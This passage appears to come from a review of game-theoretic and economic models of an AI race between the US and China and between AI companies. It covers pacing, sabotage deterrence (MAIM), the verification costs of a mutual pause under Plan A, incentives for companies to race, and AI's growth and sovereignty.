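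Pacing can survive a longer lag when the hazard is higher. With a 3 percent hazard and the other numbers as before, the formula gives a limit of nearly 12 years. At 2.1 percent, just above the point at which pacing becomes worthwhile, the limit is a little over one year. At 5 percent or more, there is no limit, because racing is no longer worthwhile even against a rival that has been slow to react. (Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, though by a weaker test that does not require threats to be credible.) So secrecy does the most damage where the case for restraint was already marginal. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work. For states, the equivalent would be letting a rival's inspectors or a trusted third party into the laboratories.

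The companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), separates slow news from distrust as obstacles to stopping. Unlike in the pacing model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the hazard comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. Past that point, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops first, the other will follow, so neither has a reason to go further.

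This chain no longer holds when a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. Until it finds out, it keeps advancing and the danger continues. In the paper's numerical example, racing forever can be an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, so slow detection makes ruin possible but not inevitable.

The model represents distrust as a chance that the rival is not rational and will never stop, whatever it sees. Suppose news takes two units of time to arrive on average. The paper's formulas imply that if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may stop at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks quickly as trust rises. Such low levels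 of trust can prevent a race only because the example makes racing extremely dangerous, with a hazard ten times the discount rate.

A modest improvement in monitoring could undo an agreement that depends on both sides stopping at the same time, while a larger one could make it worthwhile to stop first. For example, two firms might each put the chance that the other is rational at about 8 percent. If news of the other's move takes three units of time to arrive, both can stop together at an agreed moment. If it takes one unit, the wait is short enough that each would rather keep going until it sees whether the other stopped, so the agreement collapses. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow almost immediately.

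### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, two states can each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays an investment cost, I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it is worth V, of which the other state gets a share, S. If it is unsafe, both states lose D.

The expected loss from an unsafe system, (1 − π)D, is the same for the state that deploys and the state that doesn't, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better than going second whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). But going first is worth more than zero only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, and it widens as D increases. In this region, a state prefers deploying first to being second even though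 it expects to lose by deploying.

For example, if I = 1, π = 0.8 and S = 0, going first is better than going second when V is above 1.25. If D is also 20, going first has a positive payoff only when V is above 6.25. The payoffs below use V = 5, which is between these two thresholds.

| Outcome for one state | D = 20 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −1 | −17 |
| Its rival deploys first | −4 | −20 |
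| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Going first is better than going second by 3 in both columns, so D cancels out of that comparison. But the comparison leaves out the last row. If a state expects its rival to wait, deploying lowers its payoff by 1 when D is 20 and by 17 when D is 100, so a worse disaster does deter it. This is the trust dilemma from step 2 of the earlier example.

Tan's answer is that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model, which takes the rival's acceleration as the default, with that of Abraham and colleagues, who study states that can still choose whether to accelerate. His argument has some merit. If V is rising and both states expect deployment to become profitable eventually, each has a reason to move slightly before the other, and fear of being second can push deployment back into the suicide region. But Tan doesn't derive this from the path of V. He describes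 V as evolving randomly over time, yet he calculates his thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment.

Much of Tan's contrast between AGI and nuclear weapons comes from the same assumption about the other player. In the nuclear case, he sets the payoff from waiting at roughly zero, because a state that does not strike survives. A larger D then makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI case, he assumes that a state that waits faces a rival that deploys.

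This also explains why Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about the effect of a higher hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader that slows down lowers the hazard, and its rival may slow down too, so a higher hazard favours restraint. In Tan's model, waiting does not lower the hazard. He concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alarms governments, would not slow the race unless it led them to change the payoffs.

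It could even speed up the race. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has a 0.8 probability of being safe and its rival's only 0.7. With D at 20, going first avoids an extra expected loss of 2, which is more than the investment cost of 1. In what Tan calls the saviour's trap, the state would rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even if AGI had no economic value, and raising D strengthens this preference.

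Tan's two remedies change the payoffs directly. One is a financial penalty that falls only on a state or firm that deploys an unsafe system, which removes the cancellation. The penalty would have to be 2D to delay deployment until it benefits the two players jointly, and Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe. The other remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above and D at 20, the second state would need about 44 percent of the value of a safe AGI.

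Tan says his model is consistent with the acceleration of AI development in 2024 and 2025, when experts were warning of catastrophe. But development could also have accelerated because leaders thought a catastrophe was unlikely, or gave it very little thought.

### Sabotage

Root's games for RAND add the option of attacking the other side's programme. In the first, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds features one at a time. "Wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry less stable. Conditions in which the two sides might cooperate to stop AGI from spreading appear only when he includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

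The result for repeated play is unusual, because repetition normally helps cooperation. Suppose each country in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 12, 1 and 0 threatens to race forever once the other has raced. A country that cheats then gains 2 in the current round and loses 9 in every later one. Holding back is worthwhile if a country values the next round at least 18 percent as much as the present one. Fudenberg and Koh use a similar threat to sustain pacing. Repetition does not help if cheating can produce a breakthrough that ends the contest before the other side responds, because the loser can no longer punish the winner.

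In Root's first game, the two countries carry out sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want it to remain a threat. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals, from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres.

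The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals have a reason to intervene in both cases, and a state that expects them to might not try to build it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US think tank IAPS, adds that rivals have a reason to act early, because once AI automates AI research, a small lead could grow quickly and the leader could use it to interfere with their programmes.

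MAIM adds sabotage to the options in Tan's model, where the follower can only deploy or wait. The threat of sabotage works only if a state that holds back is left alone. In Root's opening game, sabotage is each side's best policy whatever the other does, so a country expects to be attacked either way and gains nothing by stopping.

China would also carry out the threat only if it believed that the American project was likely enough to harm it and that sabotage was likely enough to succeed. Suppose, as a made-up example, that China believes the project has a 50 percent chance of causing it a loss of 100, and that retaliation for sabotage would cause it a loss of 30. Sabotage that succeeds with probability s prevents an expected loss of 50s, so China would carry out the threat only if s were above 0.6. If it put the chance of the loss at 20 percent, even certain success would prevent an expected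 loss of only 20, which is less than the loss from retaliation, so China would not carry out the threat.

Critics dispute each of these quantities. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If so, s would be very low for conventional sabotage, and the cost of anything stronger would be enormous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also examine the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

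The size of the feared loss is also uncertain. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If so, a follower has less to fear and less reason to strike. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, they may not see an American project as a mortal threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Fearon but warns that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

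AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects to MAIM on the grounds that states would struggle to know when to act. Unlike missiles or aircraft, AI capabilities are hard to count, and tests of them are imprecise. A state that waits for clear evidence may find that its rival's lead is already decisive, but if it acts on early signs, it may attack a harmless project.

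Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that a superpower would not stand by while its rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, and the task is to make them stabilising. This prediction about states' behaviour depends on beliefs about what the winner would gain, which the critics question.

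Better monitoring would help MAIM by letting a state see when a rival crosses a line, but it can also show a state that it is about to lose the race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, since each can see that the other is not about to deploy. Near the end, a follower that sees its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own. It would have the same reason to sabotage the rival instead, if it could. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize for whoever comes second.

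*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient and prepare to counter its adversaries' military uses of AI, whatever course the technology takes. This strategy does not rely on deterrence or an agreed slowdown. Resilience would reduce what a country stands to lose by being second, and so weaken its motive for striking first. It would also make sabotage less effective, a drawback for anyone relying on the threat of sabotage to prevent a race.

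## A calibrated model of compute growth, catching up and a verified pause

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm that cheats in secret moves at the same top speed no matter when it starts. Gan drops that assumption because chips keep accumulating during a pause. A country that cheats in the second year therefore has far more compute than one that cheats on the first day, and its rival has less time to respond. Gan calculates how long a pause could last before the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the pause is worth, and presents the result as a test for Plan A, a proposed US-China agreement.

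### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario with technical supplements. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call to delay superintelligence to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan. American leaders in the scenario make only good decisions, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when cheating benefits them.

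In Gan's outline, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They stop frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, huge numbers of these systems research how to make stronger AI safe.

The deal has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how it would. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through customer records and move them into licensed data centres open to inspection by the other side's auditors. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of the chips. The monitoring technology does not exist yet, but the post expects it could be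 ready in one to two years.

*A short summary of AI 2040: Plan A* includes two other provisions. Under "total research transparency", companies would publish their algorithms but keep their trained models private. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to stop the other from taking them.

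China might accept because it shares some of the fear and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. That partly answers Salib's objection that China will not agree to stay in second place. The plan limits the length of the pause because treaties tend to break down and a hidden programme would eventually succeed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible but has no procedure for making decisions. Gan's model doesn't fill that gap, since it covers only whether each country would comply with the deal.

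### Why a six-month lag can mean a year of catching up

Gan's model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader completes this takeoff period in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, but research has diminishing returns, and quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research. Compute growth alone therefore doubles that pace every year. Better models also make research more productive, up to tenfold by the end, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Gan places three quarters of the hazard in the second half.

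Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later level of capability. A year of research at the normal level of 5 percent of compute reduces the later hazard by about 64 percent. Quadrupling that share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, so returns diminish here too. A pause lets the leader build up more of this knowledge before the most dangerous stage.

The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the gap at first shrinks by a + δG₀ a month. The contribution from diffusion then fades as the gap, G, closes. Solving the equation dG/dt = −(a + δG) for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

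T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the follower gains 1 unit of capability a month from its own research and initially another 3.9 from diffusion. At that combined speed of 4.9 units a month, a six-month lag is a gap of 29.4 units. If the leader stops, the follower covers about 20 units in the next six months. Its speed falls to 2.2 units a month over that time because there is less left to copy, so the last 9 units take about six months more. If all 4.9 units a month came from its own research, the follower would keep that speed and catch up in six months.

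The catch-up time of about 12 months is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates both this time and a lag of four to eight months, and Gan works backwards to find how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In the simple version above, a lag of four months implies that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and a lag of eight months implies 58 percent. The full model, in which the follower's own research speeds up over time, gives the 81 percent mentioned earlier.

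That result implies that the follower's own research is very weak, equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute. If China's research is stronger than that and its lag is still six months, China would catch up in less than a year.

The formula also helps compare ways of slowing a follower. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. For larger changes, Gan runs the full model. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months. Halving diffusion, a stand-in for better protection of algorithms, adds 2.9 months. These figures don't account for the policies' cost or feasibility.

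### Slowing down alone

A leader that stops without an agreement has 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it slows down instead, it can keep its lead indefinitely by using as little as 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research. But the lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving no time to respond to a surprise.

How the leader slows down strongly affects the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project proposes several forms of domestic regulation and thinks the best, if governments could run it well, would be a cap on each company's risk, enforced by outside assessors. In Gan's simulation, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody else is developing AI, but if the follower is racing, it raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most at the end of the takeoff period, when the hazard is highest,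 so the follower catches up at a very dangerous level of capability with less safety knowledge.

A fixed division of compute does much better. If the leader puts 5 percent into capability research, 25 percent into safety and the rest into serving customers, the global chance falls to 41 percent. This division is close to another of the AI Futures Project's proposals.

The comparison is probably unfair to the risk cap. The AI Futures Project wants to spend more time at high capability partly because more capable AI would be better at safety research, but in Gan's calibration a month of safety research is worth the same at every level of capability. The AI Futures Project would also loosen the cap if China sped up, whereas Gan's ceiling is fixed.

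### The price of deterring a secret advance

If both countries pause, each may still advance in secret. Gan models this as a game in which two countries decide whether to accept an agreement with a given amount of monitoring and then whether to obey it.

Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The two share control equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

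| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, inspectors may discover a secret advance within the response window, while the other country can still respond. That country then restarts its own programme, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because continuing to wait would give that country only 0.6.

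A country gains 2.2 over racing if it cheats successfully and 1.5 if it cooperates. It will therefore comply if its chance of escaping detection is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. If monitoring detects cheating an average of m times a month and the window lasts w months, the chance of escaping is e^(−mw), so deterrence requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation yields only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month, about one every 18 months. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

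For a cheating follower, Gan sets the window equal to the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. This window shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply, because a secret programme that starts later begins with more compute.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
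| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, cooperation is worth less than the 1.0 from racing. At month 24, the countries could still deter cheating, but each would have to give up 1.8 to protect a gain of 1.5. An inspection standard that was adequate at first may also become useless, since discovering a cheat after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

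Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that did cheat would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even at the start of the pause, with as much monitoring as the countries would pay for, it would succeed 51 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take more than three times as much monitoring. The agreement holds in the model because both governments know the odds and care only about their average payoff. A leader who liked to gamble, or who thought the inspectors were incompetent, might cheat anyway. As in the trust dilemma, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout.

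### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs one at a time:

| Change | Last month at which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower starts with a catch-up time of 9.1 months | 8.0 |
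| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |

With cheaper monitoring, the limit comes from the length of the pause. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and a follower that started cheating after 31.8 months could not catch up before the leader's planned restart.

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, though it doesn't slow a country that cheats. The added value weakens the temptation to cheat and raises the monitoring cost the countries will accept. In the simulation, the research cuts the risk during and after a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Verifying the research would add to the cost of monitoring, and the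 benefit disappears if it adds more than 27 percent.

Shortening the starting catch-up time by three months shortens the agreement by almost eleven months. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. That is too short for an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring, but one could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

This is a problem for Plan A, which would bring the two countries level by raising a common limit on capability. Equal capability would make the plan attractive to China but also harder to enforce, because any secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead. How long the agreement lasts therefore depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead requires as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in the first 12 months of the takeoff period, the agreement lasts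 until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, no agreement is possible.

### How much weight the dates can bear

The AI Futures Project is highly uncertain about how fast and how dangerous a takeoff would be, and it gives the 18 months and the 75 percent only "for the sake of example". Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without any evidence about what the two governments value or what inspections would cost. (The paper also discloses that Gan used the AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and then checked the output.)

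The game also assumes much lower risks than the simulation that supplies the catch-up times, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race instead of 80 percent. With the higher figure, a leader that caught its rival cheating would not want to restart, because joining the race would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, which is worse than waiting. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement lapses at month 10.4. If Gan instead uses 25 percent for the risk of full-speed development, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lapses almost immediately, at month 0.1.

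So the agreement can be too dangerous to enforce if the risk is very high and not worthwhile if the risk is moderate. The date of 18.9 months assumes a risk outside both ranges. The length of the takeoff period affects this date much less. Doubling it to 36 months moves the date only to month 19.1, but it raises the chance of catastrophe that remains with a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 10.3 percent.

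The benefit of pausing depends even more on what happens after the first country completes the takeoff period. In Gan's main case, its completion ends the danger from both programmes, for example because the winner stops the other one. A 24-month mutual pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If the follower's programme instead runs to completion, the same pause lowers it only from 99 to 79 percent, because the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate and remains dangerous after the leader has finished. The 7 percent figure therefore depends on there being a decisive winner, which is what each government fears its rival will become.

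Gan also counts a cheating follower as successful once it passes the leader's frozen level of capability, but in the calibration, passing that level doesn't win the race. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower gets ahead but has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. A payoff of 3.2 for cheating makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for an attack. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat, and the leader would be more tempted to.

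What counts as success also explains why the AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Gan's follower has to pass a rival only six months ahead and catches up mostly through diffusion, whereas the hidden programme in Plan A has to reach an intelligence explosion on its own. That task also takes a long time under Gan's equations. A programme limited to a fixed 1.5 percent of the leader's initial compute, all used for research, would need about 15 years to complete a takeoff period that lasts 18 months at full speed.

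If the agreement collapsed openly, each country could use all the chips it had accumulated. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this could make the resulting intelligence explosion ten times as fast. At Gan's growth rates, a five-year pause would end with about 1,000 times as much compute and 32 times the research capacity, if chip production could keep doubling for that long. The AI Futures Project proposed mutually assured compute destruction because of this danger. That might help if a country broke the agreement openly, but it would do nothing about an undetected advance.

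### What drives companies to race

A government that wanted to keep a pause would also have to restrain its own companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies why companies race, using the same takeoff model for three companies in one country. Each chooses how much compute to put into capability research. A company that finishes earlier gets its reward sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any of the three destroys what all of them have.

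When the companies race, they put 50 percent of their compute into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule held them all to the share that maximised their joint payoff, they would put in 0.06 percent, take 69 months and run a 6 percent risk.

Gan measures the incentive to race by how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard before a company would accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent a month is enough. A racing company requires 8.3 percent:

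| Source of the incentive | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Impatience (a later reward is worth less) | 0.25 |
| Each company ignores the harm its risk does to the other two | 0.50 |
| A head start improves its odds of winning the prize | 7.5 |

The contest for the prize looks overwhelmingly important here, but the parts multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the harm it causes requires three times as large a reduction in hazard to give up any advantage, including a better chance at the prize. If it counted all of the harm, the contest would contribute only 2.5 percent a month. The effect of removing the contest therefore depends on what else has changed:

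| Scenario | Compute used for research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| Race without a contest for the prize | 0.33 percent | 12 percent |
| Race in which each company counts all the harm from its own risk | 3.1 percent | 33 percent |
| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 6 percent |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If the companies already count all the harm, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. On average, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If the risk of full-speed development is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, that average falls to 44 percent, and the harm that companies ignore becomes the larger cause.

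Gan also estimates the size of the contest as a residual. The paper assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, finds that impatience and ignored harm explain 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, and attributes the rest to the prize. But companies would also hurry if they thought the danger was small. Gan finds that if the full-speed risk were below about 12 percent, impatience and ignored harm alone would push research past 50 percent of compute. The surveys of AI researchers that the paper cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, which is low enough for the model to explain a race without a contest.

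Restraint by one company achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule does. If one of the three adopts the 0.06 percent share, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent.

Full openness would work as well as the common rule. If every company published its findings immediately, no company could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all of them equally. Each would then weigh the whole risk and slow to the coordinated pace. Plan A's research transparency would apply a similar idea to both countries. If only American companies published their findings, however, they would also help their Chinese rivals catch up.

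Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in the model each company has as much reason to race as before. Better safety work would still lower the risk, but companies would race harder because racing would be less dangerous, which would offset part of the gain. If every company raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute and used the other 75 percent for other research, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent.

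This is a narrow test of the accord. The companies in the model choose only how much compute to use for research. They earn nothing from customers while they race, so they are willing to stop serving customers altogether. The model also leaves out the possibility that an auditor could slow development by persuading a board to delay a dangerous system.

A binding American rule would have a different weakness, because it would not apply to China. In the agreements paper, Gan finds that if the leading country's companies all cut research to 0.06 percent, the foreign follower overtakes them after about 13.6 months. Without extra safety research, the best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent, which leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. More than half of that risk comes from the follower's programme.

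## Economic and system models of compute, capital and influence

Gan takes the growth of compute as given and models how countries and companies use it. Other researchers study the resources themselves and focus less on the decision to race. They ask how much AI adds to a country's output, what limits its growth, and how a state that controls chips or models gains power over others. Only some of this work uses equations, and the rest consists of diagrams, chip counts and written scenarios.

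### AI as a helper and AI as a producer

Qian and Liu call their comparison of China and the United States a multi-agent simulation, though no agent in it makes a decision. It consists of five formulas for national output:

- In Model 1, people work with the country's whole capital stock.
- In Model 2, 15 percent of the capital goes to AI, which makes workers more productive. The benefit grows along an S-shaped curve as AI matures.
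- Model 3 adds a network effect, which grows with the square of the number of AI agents per worker.
- In Model 4, AI produces output by itself, alongside people. Its output depends on the number of agents, their capital and their efficiency.
- Model 5 adds the network effect to Model 4.

In Qian and Liu's model, the United States produces $15.9 trillion a year with only human workers, and China produces $9.0 trillion. China has nearly five times as many workers and 44 percent more capital, but Qian and Liu give American workers a much higher efficiency, which they calculate from each country's 2010 GDP.

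AI assistance barely changes the comparison. The formula raises output by about 23 percent in both countries once the technology matures, and the American gain is larger by less than one percentage point. This edge comes from a slightly higher labour share and an earlier start on the S-curve. Qian and Liu credit it to better computing infrastructure, but compute is not an input to the formula. Network effects add only 0.87 percent to American output and 0.42 percent to Chinese output after 20 years. In these versions, the United States keeps its lead because of its initial advantage.

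In Model 4, China nearly catches up. These figures, in trillions of dollars, follow from the paper's formulas:

| Source of output | US, start | US, year 20 | China, start | China, year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.8 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| AI | 4.6 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 |
| Total | 19.4 | 21.3 | 17.0 | 20.8 |

AI output grows at almost the same rate in both countries, 43 percent in the United States and 44 percent in China. China's total output grows faster only because AI supplies half of it from the start, compared with about a quarter in the United States.

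That head start comes mainly from a count of users. For China, Qian and Liu multiply 230 million users of generative AI by 65 percent, the share of survey respondents who said their organisations used it regularly, to get 149.5 million "agents". For the United States, they take the 28 percent of employees who have used generative AI at work, which gives 44.5 million. The two counts measure different things, and neither measures how many AI agents a country could run, which depends on its compute. If China had the American number of agents, the gap would start at $6.7 trillion and would not shrink.

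The result also depends on China devoting 15 percent of its capital to AI. Elsewhere in the paper, Qian and Liu set China's share at 5 percent because its use of AI is less automated. With that figure, the gap falls only from $5.1 trillion to $4.6 trillion.

The estimate of AI's efficiency is even weaker. Qian and Liu hold human efficiency at its 2010 level and attribute to AI any part of 2019 GDP that workers and capital then don't explain. This method implies that AI produced about 40 percent of China's GDP and 30 percent of America's in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. It counts any gains from better education, management or ordinary technology during the 2010s as AI's contribution.

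In further runs, Qian and Liu let the number of Chinese agents grow faster, using installations of industrial robots as a guide, and let Chinese AI become as efficient as American AI. Equal efficiency alone would bring China's output to about $26 trillion after 20 years, well past the American total. China can overtake only because the model assumes that its AI catches up while the efficiency of American AI stays fixed. This model, too, lacks the loop from revenue to compute, because neither country reinvests its extra output.

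### Growth loops and their limits

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses a causal-loop diagram to study how far a nation controls its own AI. Arrows in the diagram connect quantities that affect each other. A plus on an arrow means that the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus means that they move in opposite directions. A chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point forms a loop. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when growth funds more growth. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as when growth uses up the electricity it needs.

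To model AI growth within a country, Clancy and Naugle use a pattern that system modellers call growth and underinvestment. Demand for AI makes some input scarce, such as accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI), electricity, water or skilled staff. The shortage prompts investment, and the new capacity allows demand to grow again. But the capacity arrives after a delay, and if the shortage lasts too long, demand falls and the reason to invest disappears. The delays differ between inputs, so a state that can buy chips in one year but needs five to build a power station will have idle chips, however much money it has.

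A second reinforcing loop can start between countries. When one state sees its rival's AI as a threat, it puts more workers, power and water into its own, which the rival then sees as a threat. Each can also try to reduce the other's inputs through sabotage, cyberattacks, economic pressure or campaigns that stir up local opposition to data centres. Clancy and Naugle point out that such attacks have already begun. On 1 March 2026, Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones.

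A country short of inputs can borrow foreign models and data centres, which lets it grow past its own limits but leaves it dependent on the supplier. Clancy and Naugle compare this to an air force that flies from another country's aircraft carriers. They measure a nation's power in AI partly by its total computing speed, and its sovereignty by the share it controls. Suppose a country owns 2 units of computing speed and rents 8 more from an ally. On computing speed alone, its power is 10 units and its sovereignty is 20 percent, and it would lose four fifths of that power if the ally ended the contract.

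Clancy and Naugle's diagram shows where pressure could be applied but not how much it would achieve, because they haven't yet turned it into a numerical simulation. Their S-shaped curve for AI growth, which levels off when inputs run short, is hypothesised rather than computed. They also assume that states will manipulate access to AI. Without numbers for the delays and the strength of each arrow, the diagram can't show whether the arms race or the shortage of electricity would dominate.

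### What cheaper compute does to safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines whether the price of compute affects how safely developers race. In the model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A disaster harms everyone and makes winning worthless.

Performance is p = BX_p^β, where X_p is the compute used for performance. Safety is s = AX_s^α p^(−θ), where X_s is the compute used for safety and s is the odds of avoiding disaster. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

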